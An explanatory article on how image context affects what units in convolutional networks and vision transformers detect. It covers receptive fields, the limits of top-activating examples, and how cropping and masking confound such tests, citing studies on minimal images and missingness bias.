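# How image context affects what units in neural networks detect

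## What does it mean for a unit to detect something in an image?

An image network is a program that turns the pixels of a picture into a result, most often a label such as "Labrador retriever". Along the way it computes thousands of intermediate numbers. Engineers don't decide beforehand what these numbers should stand for; the network learns how to compute them by training on large collections of pictures. Much of the research on how such networks work internally studies these numbers one at a time. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that produces a single number for a given input and could have a meaning of its own. That number is the unit's activation, and a unit "fires" when its activation is high. To find out what a unit does, researchers commonly run a large set of pictures through the network, select the ones on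 which the unit fires most strongly, and name the unit after what those pictures have in common.

Suppose that the strongest pictures for one unit all show the ears of dogs. "Dog ear" is the natural name, but the pictures allow three readings. The unit may respond to ears of that shape, whatever they are attached to. It may respond to dogs, with the ear as the most telling piece of evidence. Or it may respond only to the combination, an ear on a dog's head. Ordinary photographs rarely separate these, because nearly every dog ear in a photograph comes with a dog. The readings come apart on pictures that a photo collection seldom holds:

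| Picture | If the unit responds to ears | If it responds to dogs | If it responds to ears on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, ears visible | fires | fires | fires |
| Dog, ears hidden | silent | fires | silent |
| Ear with no dog | fires | may fire weakly, since an ear is some evidence of a dog | silent |

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes several "floppy ear" units in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which appear to differ in the droop, length and surroundings of the ears they detect. The surroundings are the context, meaning everything in the picture outside the region under study.

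### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. It passes small square filters over this grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. Most networks then set negative totals to zero. Because the same filter is applied to every part of the image, its outputs form a grid called an activation map, with high numbers where the local pattern fits the weights. A layer has many filters, and each filter's map is one channel of the layer. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, note that some researchers call a whole channel a neuron, while others use that word for one position within it. The word "unit" can refer to either.

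AlexNet, the 2012 network that Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 pixels square and moving four pixels at a time. Later filters work on the maps from earlier layers instead of on pixels, so they respond to patterns in the earlier filters' outputs. Pooling layers in between keep only the largest value in each small window, which loses some information about exact position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, give this architecture's map sizes as 55 × 55 numbers after the first layer, 13 × 13 after the fifth and 6 × 6 after the last pooling.

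From there on, the units no longer form a grid. The first fully connected layer takes weighted sums over all the pooled values, with a separate weight for each position, so a pattern's position can still affect the result. Two more such layers follow. The last has 1,000 units, one per category, and their raw values are the class scores. A final step, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Feature Visualization* (2017) points out that a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. "Class evidence" therefore means the amount by which a region or a unit raises the class score.

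A vision transformer instead cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes an additional class token, which belongs to no patch and later serves as the output. One version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, takes 336-pixel images in 14-pixel patches and so has 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. Each layer then updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, a step called attention. After a single layer, a token that began as a patch of a dog's ear can carry information about the whole dog.

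In both kinds of network, one neuron may fire for unrelated things, such as cellphones and rulers in an example from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these mixed responses by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature then counts as a unit. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) used dictionaries 32 times as long as the token vector, with about 30 features active per token. Even with these cleaner units, it can be unclear what a unit detects. Ro and colleagues observe that a feature labelled "dog" may draw on the whole animal or mainly on the texture of its fur.

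### How much of the picture can reach a unit

In a convolutional network there is a hard limit on the context that can affect a unit at a given position. All the pixels that could affect it make up its receptive field, and the width of that field follows from the design of the network alone. Write k for the width of a layer's filter or pooling window, s for its stride (how far it moves at each step), j for the distance in input pixels between neighbouring positions of a map, and r for the width of the receptive field. Start from a single pixel, with r = 1 and j = 1, and apply at each layer l:

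rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) · jₗ₋₁

jₗ = jₗ₋₁ · sₗ

A wider filter adds more pixels to a unit's receptive field, and it adds even more if earlier layers have spaced neighboring positions farther apart in the image. VGG-16, a classifier from 2014, is a convenient example because all its filters are 3 × 3 with stride 1 and all its pooling windows are 2 × 2 with stride 2.

| After | Spacing j | Receptive field r |
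|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutions | 1 | 5 |
| pooling | 2 | 6 |
| 2 convolutions | 2 | 14 |
| pooling | 4 | 16 |
| 3 convolutions | 4 | 40 |
| pooling | 8 | 44 |
| 3 convolutions | 8 | 92 |
| pooling | 16 | 100 |
| 3 convolutions | 16 | 196 |

The last convolutional layer thus has a receptive field 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. Araujo, Norris and Sim derive an equivalent formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They give 212 pixels for VGG-16 because they include one more pooling layer, which adds 16. For ResNet-50, a deeper network, they give 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image.

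An ear 40 pixels across would fill about 4 per cent of the dog-ear unit's receptive field. The rest could contain the head, the collar and a lot of lawn. So a bright spot directly over the ear on the activation map shows where the unit fired, but is much weaker evidence of which pixels made it fire.

The receptive field is only an upper bound on the pixels that affect a unit appreciably, which make up its effective receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that the effective field is smaller because central pixels reach the unit by more paths than pixels near the edge. If ten layers each add up two neighbouring values in a single row of pixels, the output depends on 11 pixels, but the middle pixel reaches it by 252 paths and each of the outermost pixels by just one. With more layers, the influence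 of the pixels approaches a bell curve. For n layers with equal weights and filters k wide, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of width 3 have a receptive field of 41 pixels and a standard deviation of about 3.7, so most of the influence comes from the middle 15 pixels or so. The effective receptive field grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field grows in proportion to that number.

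Real networks have unequal weights, and training changes them. Luo and colleagues measured each pixel's influence as the change in a unit's output when that pixel changes slightly. In a network that labels the parts of street scenes, the theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide. Training increased the effective field's diameter from about 100 pixels to almost 150, but most of the theoretical field still had little influence.

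Zhou and colleagues measured the same quantity by covering parts of images. They took the pictures that most activated a unit and made about 5,000 copies of each, with an 11-by-11-pixel random patch in a different place in every copy. They recorded how much the activation changed, then centred and averaged the resulting maps. After the last pooling layer, units with a theoretical field of 195 pixels had a measured field of about 72 pixels in a network trained on scenes and 70 in one trained on objects. Both are still wider than our 40-pixel ear. Averaging may also understate context, since the effect of a background patch that matters in one picture can disappear when averaged with pictures where it doesn't. Later work computes effective fields for single images. A small patch also hides only a little of the lawn at a time, which may not affect the activation if the remaining lawn carries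 the same information.

In a vision transformer, attention connects every patch to every other from the first layer onwards, so the receptive field of any later token is the whole image. We can only find out how much of the image a unit depends on by measuring it.

### Presence, causation and sufficiency

"This unit detects dog ears" can mean that dog ears are present when the unit fires, that the ears cause it to fire, or that an ear is enough to make it fire without the rest of the dog. Each claim needs a different kind of test.

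The usual evidence that a unit detects something is how many of its top-activating examples, the pictures or patches on which it responds most, contain that thing. Zhou and colleagues showed paid workers the 60 images that most activated each unit and asked them to name a common theme and mark the images that did not fit. Around 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images.

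Such a score gives the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept, but not how often the unit responds when the concept is present. (Some papers call this share "precision" and others call it "recall", so it is safer to spell it out.) Gale and colleagues describe an AlexNet unit for which the two measures differ widely. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies, which would make it a Monarch detector by the three-quarters standard. But the set held 1,241 Monarch images, all of which AlexNet had classified correctly. Only those 59 reached that level of activation, and 72 did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in Monarch images than in others.

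We also can't tell from a unit's strongest examples how broad its name should be. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that fires for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" fits every picture that makes the unit fire, so it scores as well as "pet". If we instead score a name by how often the unit fires when the concept is present, "animal" drops to a half, but "dog" gets full marks although it is too narrow. The same problem arises with the dog-ear unit, because "ear", "dog", "fur" and "animal" would each fit all of its strongest pictures.

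A stricter definition of detection requires a unit to be active where a concept appears, not just when it appears somewhere in the image. *Network Dissection*, the method behind *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), measures this by dividing the overlap between the area where a unit is highly active and the area the concept occupies by the total area the two cover. In a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, though a match required only 4 per cent overlap. Even a perfect overlap would show only that the activity and the concept coincide in location. Each unit has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, and the overlap would not establish what in that field made the unit fire.

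To test whether a feature such as an ear causes a unit to activate, we have to change the ear, keep the rest of the image the same, and see whether the activation changes. The simplest way is to cover the ear. Attribution methods try to answer the same question by calculating how much each region of the image contributed to an activation or a class score. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a rough version (a neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output rises with it) and says that no method so far is clearly the right one. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the chosen unit responds strongly, so whatever appears in the finished image comes from the unit's response and the constraints on the optimisation.

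*Feature Visualization* gives an example similar to our ear example. The optimised image for one GoogLeNet unit suggested the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the procedure had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the images mostly shared the texture of fur. One of the photographs that excited the unit showed a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture.

Switching a unit off is also an intervention, but it shows what the network uses the unit for rather than what makes the unit fire. Feucht and Bau describe a "snow" unit whose removal lowered a network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent.

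Sufficiency is the hardest of the three to establish, and it is easy to mistake evidence of causation for it. If a unit stops responding when the ear is covered, the ear was needed in that picture, but the unit may have needed the dog as well. Such combinations do seem to occur. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* mentions GoogLeNet units that respond to dogs only when they are on a leash, so neither the dog nor the leash would be enough alone. To tell an ear unit from an ear-on-a-dog unit, someone has to present the ear without the dog. One can cut the ear out and feed it to the network as a separate picture (a crop), or leave it in place and paint over the rest (a mask). But the crop usually enlarges the ear and moves it to the middle of the frame, and the mask puts a hard edge around it and replaces the dog with black or grey. If the unit then stops responding, these changes could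 be the reason, rather than the missing dog.

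## What changes when part of an image is cropped out and shown alone?

A crop of our 40-pixel ear, enlarged to the 224 pixels that many networks accept, shows the ear 5.6 times as wide as in the photograph. Its purpose is to remove the dog, but it changes four other properties of the input as well:

| Property | In the photograph | In the enlarged crop |
|---|---|---|
| Context | head, collar, lawn | only what fits into the corners of the square |
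| Scale | ear 40 pixels wide | ear 224 pixels wide and blurrier |
| Position | wherever the ear happened to be | centred |
| Borders | fur and grass next to the ear | the edge of the image next to the ear |
| Share of the image | about 3 per cent | nearly all |

The borders matter because most convolutional networks surround each map with zeros, called padding, so that the filters can be applied at the edges. The ear touches this padding in the crop but may be far from it in the photograph.

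If the unit responds more or less strongly to the crop than to the photograph, any of the changes in the table could be the reason. Researchers can make some of these changes separately. Shifting the whole photograph changes the position of the ear but not its size, and shrinking the photograph inside a plain frame changes the size without removing the dog. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, uses both. Its shifts are cyclic, so pixels pushed out on one side come back in on the other. Its "padded scaling" resizes the picture and adds a black or white border to restore the original dimensions, which separates the effect of resizing from that of cropping.

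### When an activation stays exactly the same

A convolutional unit computes its activation from its receptive field and nothing else. The activation at a given position is therefore guaranteed to be the same in the crop as in the photograph if:

- the whole receptive field lies inside the crop, so that no padding reaches the unit;
- nobody resizes the crop;
- the crop starts on the layer's grid (if neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, the cut has to begin a multiple of 16 pixels from the top and left edges of the photograph, or the filters will land on different pixels);
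- no earlier layer pools or averages over the whole image.

At the end of VGG-16's second group of convolutions, the receptive field is 14 pixels wide and the positions are 2 pixels apart. Suppose we cut out a 40-pixel square around the ear, starting at even coordinates, and keep it at its original size. The crop's map has 20 × 20 positions. The middle 14 × 14 positions have exactly the same values as in the photograph, but the three outermost rows and columns on each side may differ because padding has replaced fur or grass.

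By the end of the fourth group, the receptive field is 92 pixels wide, too wide to fit inside the crop. In the last convolutional layer it is 196 pixels wide, and even in the uncut photograph only 4 of the layer's 196 positions have a receptive field free of padding. The guarantee therefore covers units in early layers, which respond to small patterns, but not units in late layers, where we would look for a dog-ear unit. A late unit may still keep roughly the same activation if the missing pixels lay outside its effective receptive field.

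In a vision transformer, cropping can change a token from the first attention layer onward, even if the token's own pixels stay the same. To update a token, the layer computes a score for every token in the image, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that the weights add up to one. Suppose half of the weight for a token on a dog's ear falls on the ear's patches and half on the rest of the dog. If we show the ear alone, the total halves and the weights on the ear's patches double. The updated token then includes twice as much from the ear and nothing from the rest of the dog.

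An object's position in the image also affects its tokens. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) explain in *Alias-Free ViT* that dividing an image into patches is the same as applying a filter p pixels wide and moving it p pixels at a time, so a shift of less than a patch changes the contents of every patch. The standard design also adds a learned code for position to each token. Michaeli and Soudry built a transformer that avoids these problems, with a form of attention in which a cyclic shift of the image only shifts the tokens. But this attention still adds up information over the whole image, so removing the dog would change the ear's tokens in their network too.

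### How a larger share of the image raises the score

The class score can change even if every unit responds to the enlarged ear as it did to the small one. Many classifiers, including ResNet-50, end by averaging each channel over a 7 × 7 map and then computing a weighted sum of the averages for each class. This is equivalent to computing the class evidence at each of the 49 positions and taking the mean.

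Take an invented example in which the ear covers 5 positions, each with evidence of 8 for "dog", and the other 44 positions contribute nothing:

score = (5 × 8) / 49 = 40/49 ≈ 0.82

Now enlarge the ear so that it covers 40 positions, still with evidence of 8 at each:

score = (40 × 8) / 49 = 320/49 ≈ 6.5

The score is eight times as high, though no unit has changed what it detects.

The effect can reverse the conclusion about context. If the rest of the dog covers another 24 positions of the original photograph, with evidence of 3 at each, the whole dog scores (40 + 72)/49 ≈ 2.3. Masking the rest of the dog lowers the score to 0.82, provided the fill adds no evidence. Cropping out the ear and enlarging it raises the score to 6.5. Masking therefore suggests that the body helps the network recognise a dog, while cropping suggests that it interferes. The evidence at each position of the ear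 is the same in both tests, so the results differ only because of the averaging.

Real units may respond differently at the new scale. An ear that covers eight times the area is about 2.8 times as wide, so a filter that fitted the small ear may not fit the large one. Averaging can also hide a weaker response. If the evidence at each position dropped from 8 to 2, the enlarged ear would still score 80/49 ≈ 1.6, twice its original score. The mean over a single unit's activation map has the same problem. The maximum of the map doesn't depend on how many positions the ear covers, so it is safer for comparing a photograph with a crop.

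### Cropping the picture or cropping the feature map

We can avoid resizing the ear by running the whole photograph through the network and cropping the ear's region from a later layer's feature maps. This preserves the ear's scale, position and distance from the border. However, the units in that region have receptive fields that extend beyond it, so their activations may still depend on the rest of the dog.

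*Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) compares two kinds of crop in object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and label it. R-CNN, an early detector, crops each candidate region from the picture before the convolutions. Faster R-CNN crops it from the feature map, and YOLO doesn't crop.

Because objects and surroundings are hard to separate in photographs, Kayhan and van Gemert made pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothes. Each picture had four quadrants. The top left one held a pullover or a shirt, which the network had to tell apart, and the other three held items such as dresses, bags and sandals. The experimenters could then decide how well these neighbours predicted the answer. In the "fully correlated" condition, pullovers always appeared with a coat, a dress and a bag, and shirts with trousers, a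 sandal and an ankle boot. For the "swapped" condition they trained the networks on these pictures and then exchanged the neighbours in the test set. They trained a small network of each kind five times, with these average accuracies in per cent:

| Neighbouring quadrants | Crop from the picture | Crop from the feature map | No crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random items | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
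| Partly correlated | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Fully correlated | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Swapped | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The crop from the picture gives the same result in every row because the neighbours never enter the network. The crop from the feature map contains only the positions that belong to the pullover or shirt, but swapping the neighbours still reduces its accuracy to almost nothing. These networks had only two layers of 3 × 3 filters and two pooling layers. If the pooling windows were the usual 2 × 2, each position had a receptive field of about 10 pixels at most, while a Fashion-MNIST image is 28 pixels wide. A narrow strip of the neighbouring clothes would then have been enough to decide the answer. In deep networks, each position can be affected by much more of the surroundings. However, the neighbours in the training pictures were a perfect clue to the answer, which is rare in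 photographs, so the experiment shows how much context a feature-map crop can carry, but not how much it usually does.

Kayhan and van Gemert also tested full-sized detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labelled objects. They blacked out everything outside an object's box, then restored the background step by step. Faster R-CNN and YOLO did best with about 100 pixels of background on each side, at 90.2 and 87 per cent, and did worse with more. The effect of removing the background varied widely between objects. Faster R-CNN lost 61 per cent on bottles but did 2 per cent better on sinks. Removing the background made little difference for dogs, while both detectors lost more than 70 per cent when the dog itself was blacked out. The black areas are themselves an unusual input, and the three detectors also differ in depth and training, so we can't attribute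 all of the differences between them to the way they crop.

When researchers show patches as a unit's top-activating examples, the activations may come from whole photographs. Running such a patch through the network by itself is a separate experiment and can give a different result.

### Minimal images and fragile crops

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, tested how small a crop can get before people no longer recognise the object in it. They used ten greyscale images, each showing a different kind of object. From every patch that people could recognise, they made five reduced versions by cropping it slightly or lowering its resolution, and they continued until people recognised none of the reduced versions. About 14,000 people judged 3,553 patches, and nobody saw more than one patch from the same image. All patches were shown at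 100 × 100 pixels, so people saw them with the same enlargement as a network would.

A patch was a "minimal image" if at least half of the viewers recognised it but fewer than half recognised any of its five reduced versions. On average, the share of viewers who recognised the object fell by 57 percentage points between a minimal image and its least recognised reduced version. Ullman and colleagues also tested computer models, including a convolutional network, on the same patches and found a much smaller drop. They concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

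Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for crops that a network classifies differently after a small change. They tested three networks, VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, on 500 photographs from ImageNet, the collection on which most such classifiers learned their 1,000 categories. They cut every possible square of a given size from each photograph, resized it, and checked whether the correct label was among the network's top five. They then compared each square with others that were either shifted by one pixel or had sides two pixels shorter. If the result changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, they called the square a fragile recognition image. Changes in the two directions were about equally common.

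Crop size is measured as a fraction of the photograph's shorter side, so a 20 per cent crop covers at most 4 per cent of the area. Nearly 8 per cent of crops this size flipped for ResNet under at least one of the possible shrinks, and 0.4 per cent flipped under every one. Crops with 80 per cent of the side length contain most of the picture, but almost 2 per cent of them flipped too.

Enlarging a small crop also enlarges any shift in its position. If the photograph is 375 pixels high, a 20 per cent crop is 75 pixels wide, and enlarging it to 224 pixels turns a one-pixel shift into a shift of about three pixels. To check whether the resizing caused the flips, Srivastava and colleagues directly fed in crops that were already 224 pixels wide and found the same fragility.

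Moving a crop by one pixel shifts the object within the frame, and it also removes a line of pixels from one side and adds a new line on the other. Azulay and Weiss had already found that shifting a pattern by one pixel could change a network's output considerably (*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, 2018). To test whether this sensitivity to shifts explained the fragile crops, Srivastava and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures 32 pixels wide, and varied the window of the second pooling layer from three pixels to the whole image. A unit that takes the maximum over the whole image should give the same output wherever the pattern is.

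Researchers placed 12-pixel pictures on a black background and moved them by one pixel, which changed their position but not their contents. With small pooling windows, 75 per cent of these moves changed the network's label. With the largest windows, only 10 per cent did, mostly near the edge of the frame. The researchers then moved a 12-pixel crop window across the original picture, so that new pixels came in at the border. Large pooling windows reduced the share of fragile crops, those whose label changes after a small shift, by only about 10 per cent, and around 65 per cent of the crops remained fragile. Surrounding the crops with black instead of enlarging them led to the same conclusion. Most of the label changes in these networks seem to come from the pixels that enter and leave, though a one-pixel shift replaces a twelfth of a 12-pixel crop.

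Srivastava and colleagues also compared VGG-16's activation maps for pairs of nearly identical crops, one classified correctly and the other incorrectly. The maps looked the same in the first convolutional layer but were clearly different in the tenth. They report a similar divergence in all the cases they examined. However, they judged the maps by eye and did not measure how much individual units changed. We should also expect some difference from a one-pixel shift alone, because it moves the pattern out of alignment with the grid of the later layers. So we can't infer from the maps that a unit detects one thing in the first crop and something else in the second.

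#### Do people and networks differ?

Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 of the pairs to people, with separate groups of 20 for the two crops. The share of people who chose the right category differed between the crops by 14.5 per cent on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56 per cent. Together with the earlier study, this shows that people are sensitive to small changes in crops selected by people, as networks are to small changes in crops selected using networks.

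In an earlier study that used human viewers to select the crops, the recognition gap (the drop in recognition from the smallest recognisable crop to the next step down) was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, suspected that this way of selecting crops explained much of the difference. They repeated the search with BagNet-33, a variant of ResNet-50 with a receptive field of only 33 × 33 pixels, in place of the viewers. At each step they kept the crop or lower-resolution version that the network classified best, until its probability for the correct class fell below one half. On the original study's images, the network's gap was now 0.99, even though they compared each minimal crop with the best of its reduced versions, which gives a smaller gap than comparing it with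 the worst.

A small change in class scores can cause a steep fall in probability. With only two classes, going from a 2-point lead to a 2-point deficit lowers the probability from 88 to 12 per cent. But the fall that Funke and colleagues report for a picture of glasses, from 0.9999 to 0.0002, is too large to explain this way. It lowers the logarithm of the odds, which for two classes equals the difference between their scores, by almost 18. The last cut or loss of resolution must have removed a pattern the network relied on heavily.

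Networks trained on whole photographs may lose confidence on small crops partly because such inputs are unfamiliar. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, avoided this problem by training a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes, from 32 pixels down to 2. Each network scored all patches of its size in a picture and based its answer on the most informative ones. For 3,492 of 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the correct class fell by more than 0.5 between two consecutive sizes. Confidence can therefore drop sharply even when networks are trained on crops, although part of the drop could come from comparing two separately trained networks.

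In preliminary tests, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum had trouble with parts that several classes share. A small patch with a wheel, for example, could come from a car or a truck. Their networks often learned to recognize one of the two classes and not the other, which produced the best average result. The researchers had to replace the similar classes before continuing. A wrong label on a crop therefore doesn't show that a unit that responds to wheels failed to respond. The unit may have detected the wheel, but a wheel alone doesn't distinguish a car from a truck.

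### Tests on newer networks

The networks in these crop studies are now outdated, but small changes at the image border still affect their successors. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) resized photographs to 256 pixels, took a 224-pixel crop and shifted it by one pixel, which resembles turning the camera very slightly. Less than half a per cent of the pixels left the crop, and the labelled object stayed fully visible in their test set.

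They tested the representation, meaning the list of numbers that a network computes before choosing a label, as well as the label itself. For each crop they found the image with the most similar representation among 1,300 images of the same class, and checked whether a one-pixel move led to a different one. Their networks included DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and OpenCLIP, an open version of the caption-matching network CLIP. The figures are percentages of test images:

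| Network | Same label after a random one-pixel move | Same label after every one-pixel move | Same closest image after every one-pixel move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 46.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 62.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 65.6 |
| AFC | 99.1 | 97.3 | 89.8 |

The large modern networks give fairly stable labels, but for more than a third of the images, some one-pixel shift changes the closest match. This is a strict test because two images of the same class may be almost equally close, so a tiny change can reverse their order. Still, the result shows that a constant label is poor evidence that everything inside the network has stayed the same.

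AFC, the last network in the table, is a convolutional network designed so that its output stays the same under cyclic shifts, which move pixels around without replacing any. It still fails the strictest test for about 10 per cent of the images, so these failures must come from the replacement of pixels at the edge. Srivastava and colleagues' pooling experiment also suggested this.

Michaeli and Soudry ran similar tests on transformers. When an adversary chose the worst cyclic shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction, the accuracy of XCiT-Small, an existing transformer, fell from 82.0 to 70.9 per cent, while that of their modified version fell only from 81.8 to 81.3. In a second test, they moved a crop window, so content left the picture on one side and new content entered on the other. Their version again did best, and a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy of the networks they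 compared.

Position alone can matter very little to a layer that has learned to ignore it. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes a test in which a simple classifier labels each region of an image from DINOv2's features. The average overlap between its regions and the correct ones was 0.762 for normal images, 0.760 after a cyclic shift, and 0.476 when the images were turned upside down. The paper attributes the small effect of the shift to the classifier having learned to disregard traces of position in the features. Those traces may still be there, so a single unit's activation could change with position even when the classifier's answer does not.

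Crops are also used to help models answer questions about pictures, since enlarging a small object makes its details easier to detect. *Look Where It Counts* (2026) tests whether enlarging any part of the picture helps, using the model Qwen3-VL-8B. On questions about an object's attributes, the model scored 0.704 without a crop, 0.714 with a random crop and 0.687 with a central one. It scored 0.852 with a crop selected for the question, so the crop's content mattered far more than the enlargement. *CropVLM* (2025) shows that adding a crop corrected another model, GPT-4.1 nano, in some cases but led it away from the right answer in others.

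In *Look Where It Counts*, a tighter crop lowered the model's score on questions about the relative position of objects. The model scored 0.724 with a crop that followed the correct box around the object and 0.803 with an automatically selected crop. The paper attributes the lower score to the loss of the surroundings, which the model needs to tell where one object is in relation to another.

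## Does a network treat blanked-out surroundings as missing?

If we paint over everything in the photograph except the dog's ear, the ear keeps its size and position, whereas cropping would change them. But the paint then covers about 97 per cent of the input. The test shows how the unit responds to the ear without the rest of the dog only if the paint itself doesn't affect the unit.

### Why a convolutional network can't have a hole in its input

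A filter needs a number for every pixel under it, and black is as much an input as any other colour. Zeros aren't neutral either. Many layers add a constant to each sum, and zeros next to other values form an edge. Take a filter three pixels wide with the weights 1, 0 and −1, which responds where a row of pixels gets darker:

| Pixels under the filter | Output |
|---|---|
| fur, fur, fur (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
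| black, black, black (0, 0, 0) | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| fur, fur, black (0.6, 0.6, 0) | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 |

The filter ignores even fur and even black, but it responds to the border that the mask has created.

Later layers mix the fill with the photograph. When the surroundings are blanked out, fill covers nearly all of the dog-ear unit's receptive field, whereas a small hole blends into the image around it. By the end of VGG-16's third group of convolutions, receptive fields are 40 pixels wide, too wide to fit inside a 16-pixel hole, so every activation near the hole combines fill with real content. *Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* (2023) lists this loss of the mask pattern among the problems with zeroing out pixels.

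Engineers can build convolutions that skip holes. The method in *Designing BERT* computes outputs only at visible positions. *Sparsity Invariant CNNs* (2017) uses only the visible pixels under each filter and divides by their number:

output = (sum of visible pixels × their weights) / (number of visible pixels) + constant

But such networks learn their weights with the altered filters, while the network we want to test learned its weights from complete photographs.

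### What black patches do to class predictions

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by what fills the removed parts of an image, rather than by the loss of their content. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. For ResNet-50, they painted the removed patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they converted all patches to tokens and added position codes, then passed only the remaining patches' tokens to the attention layers.

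When half of each image's patches were blacked out at random, ResNet-50 gave a few labels far too often, among them "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labeled one photograph of a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. These labels are reasonable for a picture full of black squares. ViT-S still spread its labels about evenly over the classes.

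ResNet-50 also changed its label quickly when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least important patches first, as judged by a rough measure of each patch's influence on the network. A changed label isn't always an error, since a dog with its head blacked out could reasonably pass for another animal, so they checked how close the new label was to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated to the picture. ViT-S usually switched to a related label.

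Jain and colleagues then trained both networks again, removing half of the patches at random during training. ResNet-50 changed its labels much less often than before, while ViT-S behaved much as before. But retraining produces a different network, which may not have a unit matching the dog-ear unit we set out to test.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer that classified a brain scan correctly as "tumour", but as "healthy" once they had blacked out irrelevant patches, with the tumour still visible. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often each label occurs. If p is a label's share of the predictions on clean images and q its share on masked ones:

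bias = Σ q · ln(q / p)

If "healthy" rises from 50 to 80 per cent and "tumour" falls from 50 to 20, the bias is 0.8 ln(1.6) + 0.2 ln(0.4) ≈ 0.19. The measure stays at zero if equal numbers of scans change in each direction, so it misses errors that cancel out.

Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias without changing the network. They replace its class scores z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected result for a masked image matches the network's label for the clean one. On one of their three collections of medical images, the bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. That may be true of class scores, but the correction leaves all hidden activations unchanged, so it can't remove the bias from a test of what a unit detects.

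### Masking at every layer

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a method that comes closer to a real hole, called layer masking. The mask travels through the network with the activations, and each convolutional layer goes through the same steps:

1. Set all masked positions to zero.
2. Extend the visible content into the hole. Each masked position at the border gets the average of its visible neighbours, and this repeats until the new strip is as wide as the filter.
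3. Apply the filter.
4. Make a new mask, in which an output position counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible.
5. Pass the activations and the new mask to the next layer.

In our example, the second step puts another 0.6 next to the fur, so the edge filter gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Partial convolution, an older method, instead scales up sums at the border to make up for missing pixels. With two of three pixels visible, it would turn the false response of 0.6 into 0.9. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that, without retraining, partial convolution works even worse than leaving zeros in the hole at every layer.

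They compared layer masking with black and average-grey fills on ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all amounts of the image removed in 16 × 16 patches:

| Fill | Random patches first | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18.1 | 34.0 | 58.2 |
| Grey | 24.0 | 37.4 | 62.1 |
| Layer masking | 57.7 | 48.4 | 70.3 |

Blanking out random patches in black or grey did more harm than blanking out the most important ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that important patches tend to lie together, while random ones are scattered and resemble a maze. The mask around our ear is one connected area, so it is less likely to make the network classify the dog as a crossword puzzle. The mask's colour and outline could still affect the result.

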